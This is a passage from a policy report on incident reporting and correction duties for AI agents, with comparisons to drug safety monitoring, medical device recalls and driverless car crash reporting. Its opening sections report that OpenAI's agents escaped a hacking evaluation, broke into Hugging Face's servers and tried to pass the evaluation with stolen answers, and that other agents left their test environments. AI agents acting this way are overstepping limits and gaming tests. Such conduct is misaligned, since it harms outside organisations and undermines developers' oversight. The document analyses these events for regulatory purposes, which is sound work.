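Given only the signs that OpenAI's staff had recognised, none of the reporting deadlines would have helped during those six weeks, because unauthorised internet access during a test was a near miss at most. If OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 18 July, the Code's five-day limit expired on 23 July, two days after the company told the public. Meeting or missing that deadline may have made no difference to Hugging Face, which had stopped the intrusion itself.

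### Was OpenAI obliged to report it?

California law probably did not require a report. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the intrusion injured nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

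Each of these conditions is open to argument. The agents may have been deceptive when they tried to pass an evaluation with stolen answers, or they may simply have used every means available without hiding it. The evaluation tested their hacking skills, but attacking a real company was not part of it. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to satisfy, because the intrusion caused limited financial loss, far from the mass harm the law is meant to address.

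They also object to the structure of the rule. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk of catastrophe has grown, until someone has investigated. Requiring those findings before a report is due blocks the information that reporting is supposed to produce. Even when a report is due, the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

EU law comes closer to covering the case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. Given the facts of this incident, a similar one could easily fall outside the reporting duty.

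It is unclear whether an intrusion alone is a harm that providers must report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Sabin recounts. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which suggests that its drafters thought such a breach could be a serious incident. But the Act's definition has no separate category for cyberattacks, so an intrusion would have to cause serious harm to property, disrupt critical infrastructure or fit another listed result. If agents only read a company's files and damage nothing, the provider could argue that it doesn't have to report the intrusion.

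The model's status is an even less reliable basis for deciding whether the duties apply. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which ran 95 percent of the agents. Arnold and Llerena describe only the research model as unreleased. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had duties as its provider, and Sol's involvement could bring the whole incident within Article 55. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that the Article did not apply, even though the damage to Hugging Face could have been the same.

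Whether an incident gets reported depends heavily on how the company interprets its duty. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Hennis doubts that it had to, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account describes serious property damage or a breach of fundamental rights. Signatories to the Code recognise that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier to report in doubtful cases.

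In May, OpenAI's models also left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report of this incident, but said the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). Euractiv presents the omission as a failure to follow the rules, but also notes that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

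### Does the research exemption cover tests before release?

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" before a provider puts a system or model on the market or into service. A provider puts a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free (Weil, *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*). The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Braun, Vallery and colleagues, 2025) reads it to mean that the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

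On this reading, OpenAI owed nothing under Article 55 for its research model, because it had not supplied the model to anyone and an evaluation of hacking skills is testing in the ordinary sense. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as product legislation built around market release. In his view, lawyers have not agreed how far the AI Office's powers extend to a model that has not yet been released.

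The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties of advanced model providers apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run to its retirement. Training comes before release, so the duties could hardly begin then if the exemption covered everything before release. But the Commission may mean only that a provider preparing a model for the market must manage its risks from the start of training. In that case, a company that never intends to release a model may have no such duty.

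Other arguments depend on how the company uses the model internally. The Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, identifies four readings of the Act that would cover internal use and tests them against the exemptions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise argues that companies cannot assume a model is exempt just because they never release it.

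These arguments are stronger for a model that employees use in their daily work than for one under test. Apollo Research reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external, so an evaluation before a model's first use would remain exempt. If OpenAI was already using the research model for other work, it could no longer claim that every later test came before deployment. Even then, the Commission would probably have to show that the use was sufficiently connected to the EU.

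The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. This definition describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool. An agent that escapes a laboratory test and attacks a live company is plainly acting in the real world, but it does not easily fit the definition. If this reading is correct, a company that loses control of an agent may have no duties under the Act, even though a company that deliberately tests one on the public does.

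The exemption is weakest for a model already on the market, because new tests of it no longer come before its release, even if the company has removed the usual safeguards for the tests. For an unreleased model used only in tests, the wording favours exemption, despite the Commission's view. No court has yet decided the question.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the intrusion. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the Act, it can also request that a model be withdrawn or recalled.

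On 29 August, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information. They went to more than 30 providers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Soares says the requests covered security, independent outside testing and post-market monitoring.

Other inquiries concerned particular incidents. The AI Office questioned OpenAI about an incident involving Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to an October Euronews report and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents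 had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that Reuters relayed. The investigations would probably force the Commission to take a firm position on the research exemption, since the companies have an obvious reason to rely on it.

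Even if the Commission wins that argument, its strongest powers fit these cases poorly. OpenAI has already deactivated and quarantined the research model, so there is nothing to withdraw or recall. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed a problem, or that it has shut down one model and moved to another. He would rather regulators specify what providers must do to prevent the next incident, such as restricting a model's internet access until they have dealt with its safety problems.

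### When the harm comes before the market

An agent with network access can endanger outsiders before its maker releases it, but post-market duties are based on the assumption that the danger begins at release. Hugging Face had not bought or deployed the agents that attacked it, so it could not have read their instructions or suspended their use. It stopped the intrusion with its own security.

Release also affects what providers can learn about failures. Once a product is in use, they can learn from customers' complaints and from failures that recur across deployments. During a test, only the developer can see the early signs of failure, and it may not be looking closely. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors what its coding agents do internally, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system that is not monitored by default.

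Testing can be more dangerous than ordinary use, because developers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. Customers use the model with those filters on, so their data would reveal little about how it behaves without them. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to keep using their most capable models internally before anyone else has them, so the gaps in customer data may grow.

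Correction before release therefore has to include changes to the developer's own practices. A company might isolate its tests better, monitor them by default or change how it trains the model. Changing the training may matter most. Sabin reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, and deactivating one model doesn't change how the next one is trained.

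Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to cover unreleased models and to include loss of control even if nobody is harmed. They suggest that companies report regularly on internal models, send a short notice after an urgent incident, and provide details once they have contained it. Such rules could discourage testing, because companies that test less will find less to report. To counter this, they would also require a minimum of testing and let companies combine and anonymise some reports. This would reduce the incentive to avoid testing, but a regulator would still have to judge whether the tests were good enough.

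A right to stop should be easiest to use during testing, because the developer runs every copy and no customer loses a service when it stops them. OpenAI's staff could have ended the evaluation on 27 June. No law clearly required them to end it, or to tell anyone outside the company that they had decided to let it continue.

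## How does drug safety monitoring work, and how quickly does it catch harm?

Monitoring and correction duties for medicines, known as pharmacovigilance, have existed long enough for researchers to measure how well they work. Unlike most AI agents, a medicine reaches the public only after a regulator has approved it based on clinical trials, so pharmacovigilance has to find the harms that the trials missed.

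### Why trials miss harms

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient out of 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in trials, there is a 74 percent chance that none of them will get liver failure from it. The company would have to treat about 30,000 people for a 95 percent chance of even one case, and that case could easily appear to have another cause. Trials are also too short to reveal harms that build up over years, and they often leave out elderly people and those with several illnesses. After approval, the drug reaches a larger population in settings unlike those of the trials, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Postmarketing Safety Reports for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2014).

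Drug companies increasingly use faster US approval routes, which often accept fewer and shorter trials. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that link faster approval to more safety problems later. When regulators require less evidence before release, monitoring has to find more of the harm afterwards, and most AI agents need no approval.

### From a suspicion to a signal

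A case usually starts when a doctor, pharmacist or patient suspects that a medicine has caused harm and tells its manufacturer or the regulator. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), most of which has applied since February 2026, an EU case report needs only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and the medicine concerned. The US rule, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), is broader and covers any adverse event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". Under the AI Act, by contrast, providers must file most reports only after they have established a likely causal link. Drug regulators therefore receive many suspicions that turn out to be wrong, but they can look for patterns before anyone has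 established the cause.

Both the EU and the US require faster reporting of the most serious cases. In the EU, a company must report every serious suspected reaction to EudraVigilance, the EU's database, within 15 days of learning of it, and other suspected reactions within 90 days. The US deadline of 15 days applies to events that are both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or lists it in a milder or less specific form. The company must then investigate and report anything new within another 15 days.

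The remaining US cases go into periodic reports, which the company files every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year. In each report, the company analyses the period's urgent cases and lists what it did in response. The EU's periodic safety update reports must also assess whether earlier precautions worked. The AI Act requires no comparable periodic report from providers of high-risk systems. US drug companies must keep their records for ten years, while the minimum for a high-risk AI system's logs is six months. If a drug company fails to keep records or submit reports, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval.

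Regulators and companies then search the reports for safety signals. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) defines a signal in *Signal management* as information on an adverse event that a medicine may have caused and that needs further investigation. EMA's *2025 annual report* says the EudraVigilance database holds over 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases. That is too many for anyone to find signals by reading them. US law also requires the FDA to screen its reports, which moved to a new database in March 2026, according to the agency's *New safety information or potential signals*.

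### The proportional reporting ratio

One simple screening statistic is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. It is the share of a drug's reports that name a particular event, divided by the same share for all other drugs. Take a drug with 1,000 reports, 20 of which name liver failure:

| | Reports naming liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
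| All other drugs | 500 | 100,000 | 0.005 |

The PRR is 0.02 / 0.005 = 4. If this drug's reports resembled those for other drugs, about five would name liver failure, but 20 do. A common rule of thumb requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a statistical test showing that chance is an unlikely explanation. This drug would meet these criteria, so a reviewer would look into it.

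A ratio of 4 does not mean the drug makes liver failure four times as likely, because the calculation uses only reports, and the database does not show how many people took the drug without harm. The same 20 reports could come from 10,000 patients or from 10 million. The ratio may also be high because doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people who already have liver disease, or because a news story prompted doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored.

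If doctors reported only one case in ten of every side effect for every drug, both shares would stay the same, and so would the ratio. But uneven reporting can distort it. Suppose a scare about rashes brings in another 1,000 reports on this drug, none of which mention liver failure. The drug's share falls to 0.01 and its PRR to 2, although just as many patients have liver failure as before. Partly for this reason, EMA keeps a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause, and reviewers examine reports of them regardless of the statistics.

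### From a signal to a correction

After an EU authority validates a signal as needing further analysis, the responsible authority has 30 days to confirm it. EMA's safety committee then assesses whether the medicine is the cause. Assessors consider the patient's other illnesses and medicines, and how the reaction developed. Two fields in US case reports help with this by recording whether the problem eased after the patient stopped the drug or took less of it, and whether it came back when the patient resumed. If case reports cannot show whether the medicine is the cause, the authorities can require the company to run and pay for a safety study.

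The committee may find that no action is needed, ask for more data, or recommend urgent restrictions or a change to the product information. Regulators can also add a warning, advise against use in certain patients, or have the company write to doctors. In the worst cases they suspend or revoke the licence, unless the company withdraws the drug first. Most of these corrections leave the drug unchanged and work only if doctors and patients change how they use it.

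The EU has just replaced its main medicines laws. The new laws enter into force on 23 December 2026, but most provisions apply only from December 2028 (*New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted*, 2026, from the paediatric research network EPTRI).

### How much harm goes unreported

Most harm from medicines never reaches the official reporting systems. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for adverse reactions and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94 percent had not. Family doctors failed to report 80 percent of serious reactions, and hospitals failed to report 95 percent. In studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, a median of 85 percent went unreported.

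These figures are old, and the studies varied widely in method, but later reviews still treat the problem as unsolved. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4 percent appeared in the national reporting system. At one Australian centre, reports were filed for about 72 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so the usual rate isn't inevitable. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite earlier findings that health professionals' knowledge and attitudes are strongly related to whether they report.

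Drug companies have their own reason not to report harm fully. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported. Any monitoring system that relies on the seller's own reports has this weakness, including one for AI agents.

### How long correction takes

Serious problems often come to light years after approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third of them (71) later had a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or an FDA safety communication. The median time from approval to the first of these was 4.2 years. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites the same proportion, along with an estimate that a new drug has a 20 percent chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years.

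Of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through its accelerated route between 2011 and 2020, 36 had some later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, published in January 2026. This looks worse than the earlier result from Downing and colleagues, but it includes ordinary new warnings, which they left out. Companies withdrew only two of the 52 drugs for safety reasons.

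Regulators often strengthen drug warnings in steps. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* counted 19 boxed warnings that the FDA added to antibody drugs after approval. In 14 cases the label already carried a milder warning about the same problem, and in most of these the boxed warning came more than three years after the milder one. Regulators may have spent some of that time learning how severe the problem was. The milder warning gave patients some protection in the meantime, but only if their doctors had read it.

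Withdrawal takes longer. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) used official databases, textbooks and journals to examine medicines withdrawn in at least one country between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first published report of an adverse reaction to the first withdrawal was six years overall and three years for drugs launched after 1960. Reports of harm came sooner for more recent drugs, but this did not lead to quicker withdrawal.

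Even reported deaths often did not lead to a quick withdrawal. An earlier study, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), examined 95 drugs with fatal reactions. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, 12 during the second year, and 38 later. The delay had not shortened over 60 years.

Both studies include only drugs that at least one country eventually withdrew. They leave out drugs that needed only a warning and safe drugs that came under early suspicion, so they cannot show how long a typical drug problem lasts. A first report also does not prove that a drug should be withdrawn. Most of the withdrawals were based on case reports, and regulators who waited for better evidence were sometimes protecting patients who needed the medicine.

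Fully correcting a harm takes longer than the first withdrawal, and many of these corrections were never completed. Only 43 of the 462 medicines left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in just one country. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974. Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

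### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, caused heart attacks, and reports are poor at revealing when a drug causes such a common illness. The FDA approved it in 1999, and it was promoted as gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. In 2000 a large trial, VIGOR, found more heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib than among those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

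The FDA added the finding to Vioxx's label in 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial, showed that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The difference became clear only after about 18 months of use. The withdrawal came more than five years after approval and about four years after the first strong evidence of harm.

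Many people who took rofecoxib for arthritis pain were of an age at which heart attacks are common. A doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to blame the drug, and even a doubled risk would hardly have stood out in case reports. Detecting the increased risk required a comparison group. Onakpoya and colleagues list rofecoxib among the few drugs withdrawn on the basis of randomised trials or pooled analyses of studies. They also note that the manufacturer's withdrawal statement referred to unpublished trial data and did not mention deaths.

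An agent could do the same kind of harm. If a recruitment agent rejects slightly too many good applicants, no single employer is likely to notice, since employers reject good applicants all the time. The failure shows up only in comparisons between groups or versions, so a provider that waits for incident reports may never learn of it.

### Where agents are easier to correct

A provider that hosts its agent can compare an old version with a new one far more cheaply than Merck could compare drugs. It can randomly assign half the new tasks to each version and may see a difference within days. It can also rerun a failed task in a test environment, whereas giving a patient a suspect drug again may be dangerous.

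Logs can also remove much of the dependence on voluntary reports. Drug regulators use ratios of reports because they can't observe every patient. A provider that logs every run can count both runs and failures, and so calculate a failure rate directly. The agent in the earlier example fails badly ten times a day. If people reported 6 percent of its failures, as in the median drug study, three reports would take about five days to arrive, and 50 runs would have failed by then. If the provider could recognise every failure in its logs, it would have three cases in about seven hours. That is the best case, because a log may record that the agent sent a rejection without showing that the applicant deserved an interview.

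Corrections can also work better for AI agents than for drugs. Drug regulators mostly change the instructions, because nobody can alter a drug that people already have at home. An agent's provider can change the product itself in every country at once. The differences between countries seen with metamizole need not recur, except where customers run the agent on their own servers.

This also makes the decision to act easier. Withdrawing a drug takes it away from patients who benefit from it and may have no substitute. When a provider returns an agent to last week's version, customers usually lose only a few improvements, so the provider can act on weaker evidence, as long as the older version was safe.

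### Where the comparison fails

Drug monitoring can gather reports on a drug over many years because the product stays the same. An AI agent updated every two weeks has 26 versions a year, so 20 incident reports in that year would average less than one per version. Pooling the reports might hide a defect in one version, while separating them might leave too few to show a pattern. Each report would at least have to identify the version, as US drug reports include the lot number.

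Fast updates also spread defects quickly. A new drug reaches patients gradually, as doctors start to prescribe it, so harm to early patients can be noticed before others take it. A bad update to an agent can reach every customer overnight. Providers can make exposure more gradual by releasing each update to a small group first, which would give monitoring time to work.

The unit of harm also differs between drugs and agents. Each dose of a drug goes into one person, so regulators can compare risk per patient or per prescription. One run of an agent might send a single email or delete a company's entire database, depending on its permissions. A low failure rate per run may therefore be reassuring for an agent that can only read files but alarming for one that can also delete them.

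Drug safety depends on patients stopping treatment more than is apparent from the official paperwork. A patient who develops a rash can usually stop taking the tablets that day, long before a regulator reviews the case. If the rash then fades, stopping has limited the harm and provided evidence about its cause. An AI agent that finishes its work in nine seconds leaves no time to stop it during a run. A deployer can get similar evidence by suspending an agent and seeing whether a problem disappears, but only for failures that recur.

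The studies of drug withdrawals give another reason to be cautious about relying on quick updates. If earlier reports of harm did not lead to earlier withdrawals, much of the delay came from deciding what to do. Better technology can help an agent's provider detect and fix failures faster, but the provider can still spend weeks deciding whether to act, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face intrusion. The drug record therefore best supports relying on correction when an agent's failures are small, frequent and easy to measure, and its provider has decided in advance what result will make it roll back an update.

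### Proposals to monitor AI as regulators monitor drugs

Researchers have taken the comparison furthest in health care. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work between developers, who would track whether a model's behaviour drifts, and the organisations that adopt it, which would check its effects on clinical work and users. It warns that each organisation may keep its data to itself. EudraVigilance addresses this problem for medicines by holding reports from many companies in one database and using a common medical dictionary. An equivalent for agents would need agreed names for failures, such as deleting data without permission. It could also use a list like EMA's of events that reviewers examine from the first report, without waiting for a pattern.

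Labels could carry over to AI agents too. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) suggests extending the short fact sheets that some developers write for medical models to list an agent's tools, permissions, known failures and monitoring plan. It also calls for continual monitoring and update procedures that developers define in advance. Even simpler medical AI is well behind these proposals. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the FDA.

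*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends monitoring AI systems in the way medicines are monitored, with fresh measurements at fixed intervals and a plan for safely removing a system that starts to fail. Under this proposal, if nobody can find a way to monitor a system that changes as it learns, regulators would license it only for a short period, after which the developer would have to validate it again.

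Such a sunset clause makes the developer bear the consequences of missing evidence. In the withdrawal studies, dangerous drugs stayed on sale while authorities gathered proof or hesitated. A system whose licence lapses must stop even if nobody has reported any harm. The drawback is that a safe and useful system must also stop if its developer misses the date. For an agent that changes every two weeks, a full validation could take longer than the version lasts, so regulators would have to license a range of permitted changes and test whether the agent had stayed within it.

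## What have incident reports and recalls achieved for medical AI and driverless cars?

Medical devices and driverless cars are the closest guide to how reporting and correction duties would work for AI agents. Companies in both fields must already report harm and repair defects. Their software can also change overnight, as an agent can, unlike a medicine, which stays the same while regulators study it.

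### Reporting rules for medical devices

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. The AI Act's deadlines follow the same pattern. Device manufacturers must also report repairs and removals they carry out for safety reasons, and any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents.

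In the United States, device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Like the EU device rules, the US rules therefore cover some near misses, which the AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out.

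Incident reports matter a great deal for medical AI because most of it reaches US patients with little testing. Nearly all AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company usually doesn't have to test the product on patients first. The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI devices, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

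### What 943 reports left out

Babic and colleagues examined how well the FDA's public database of device reports tracks AI. They linked 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 reports. Of these reports, 594 were about two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor. These counts don't establish that the two products are the most dangerous, because the database, like those for drugs, does not record how often people use a product, and the two manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting.

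None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32 percent lacked a date, and 30 percent omitted the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22 percent lacked a date and 13 percent omitted the occupation. These gaps matter more for AI, because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients or staff.

The classifications were unreliable too. Two reports recorded deaths, but the text of both indicated that the device was not the cause. In another case, a patient's heart analysis wrongly came back negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. Conversely, a patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but both described failures to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone if repeated.

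The biggest gap in incident reporting is failures that no single case can reveal. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That may not be a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are too high, but no doctor treating just one of those patients would know.

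Gradual loss of accuracy is hard to report for the same reason. A cancer detector might miss five tumours in 100 when new and eight in 100 two years later, because the hospital has bought a new scanner or its patients have changed. Each missed tumour looks like the kind of error doctors already expected. Babic and colleagues found no way to report such a change to the FDA, because it is not an "adverse event". The EU's duty to report rising trends comes closer to covering it, but works only if someone recognises and counts each miss.

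Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. Manufacturers would also check whether the model treats similar patients alike. An agent's provider would need similar checks.

### Early recalls of medical AI

Recalls show how often a problem leads to formal correction. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall records in November 2024 for all 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. Sixty devices, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled. They accounted for 182 recall events, but the study counted each pairing of a recall number with a device separately, so one underlying fault could appear several times. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events,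 and delays or loss of function caused 44.

About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. This is partly because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. But one would also expect early recalls if clearance lets through faults that a trial would have caught. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty.

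When the study ended, 108 recalls (59 percent) were still open, and 20 of these had been open for more than three years. The FDA closes a recall only once it is satisfied that the company has made all reasonable efforts, so a recall may stay open after the company has repaired most of the devices. Still, the date of a recall notice is a poor measure of when patients became safe.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found a similar recall rate, 43 of 903 devices, and a median of 1.2 years from approval to recall. That is shorter than the 4.2 years that new medicines took to reach their first major safety action, but neither study of AI devices measured the correction delay, the time from the first failure to the repair. Lee and colleagues also excluded software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so a company that fixes its product without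 filing a recall may look safer in these figures than one that files.

### The US crash reporting order

Driverless cars have more demanding reporting rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021. Its current order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect that June and runs until April 2028. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises.

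A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. It has five days if the crash:

- kills someone or sends someone to hospital;
- involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- sets off an airbag;
- leads to a tow-away, if an automated driving system was involved.

Most other crashes of automated driving systems that damage property go into a monthly report. The fine for late, incomplete or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

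The order avoids two weaknesses of the AI Act. A company must report a crash even if it knows of it only from an unverified news story or customer's claim, whereas the AI Act generally requires a report only once a causal link between the AI system and the incident is likely. The order also covers prototypes on public roads, so companies must report crashes that happen during testing there.

Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. A short deadline helps little if the regulator is not ready to act on the report, and *Supporting Statements Part A*, by NHTSA official Roach (2026), explains that the agency's own follow-up often did not begin for several days. It adds that most companies contacted the agency directly after a notable crash anyway. For example, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, Waymo told the agency that day and filed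 the required report on 28 January (NHTSA, 2026).

However, the order applies only to crashes, which leaves a large gap. If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus while children are crossing, its operator need not report it under the order unless a crash results.

### How a recall becomes a software update

In US vehicle law, a "recall" is a company's formal acknowledgement of a safety defect and its plan to repair it, whereas in the AI Act it means taking a system back or disabling it. A traditional car recall may require millions of owners to visit a garage, and some never do. For driverless cars, the remedy is usually new software, as Anchorage Daily News (2023) pointed out when the robotaxi company Cruise recalled its fleet. The company can send the software over a mobile connection, so the cars need not leave the road for long.

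A company can also restrict its cars while it works on a repair. Waymo found that its software might slow down for standing water on faster roads but still drive into it. According to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo had no final remedy ready, but by 20 April 2026 it had updated its maps and tightened its weather limits for every affected car. An agent's provider could similarly withdraw one permission, such as the power to delete files, until it has fixed the fault that caused a mistaken deletion.

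### Cruise after October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman, who ended up in the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Everyone at the scene could see that a crash had happened, but Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. The rules at the time required Cruise to file one report within a day and another within ten days. NHTSA discovered the dragging by watching video it had requested from Cruise. The company disclosed the dragging in an updated report the following month, and maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith.

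NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October after receiving two crash reports involving pedestrians and finding two public accounts of Cruise cars getting too close to people in crosswalks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then took away Cruise's permit because it considered the cars a danger to the public (ABC7 News, *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty*, 2024). On 26 October, Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide, explaining in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that it wanted time to assess and address the risk.

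Cruise filed a recall for 950 cars on 7 November. The correction delay was 24 days if counted to the fleet's stop, or at least 36 if counted to the repair. The stop came first because it did not require knowing why the software had behaved as it did.

The faulty behaviour was meant as a safety measure. Cruise had designed the car to move out of the road after a collision, which is sensible after a minor bump but dangerous when someone is under the car. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise estimated that its old software might have caused a similar crash with a serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would have such a crash about once every five to 50 weeks, but no individual driver or passenger could learn of the fault from experience.

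Cruise said that with the new software, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. But it sent the update to supervised test cars (NHTSA, 2023) and closed before returning to driverless service. It therefore never tried the fix in the driverless conditions in which the crash had happened.

The investigation produced far more data than the crash reports had. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 2,759 reports about how its cars avoided pedestrians or behaved after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and only five of those conflicts ended in a collision. A regulator that receives only crash reports therefore misses most of the evidence a company holds about near misses.

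In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. It also had to report its mileage, the number of cars it was running, traffic violations and important software updates. NHTSA could have used the mileage to calculate how often Cruise's cars failed, which it cannot do under the general order. But the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, because Cruise had gone out of business and none of its software was on public roads.

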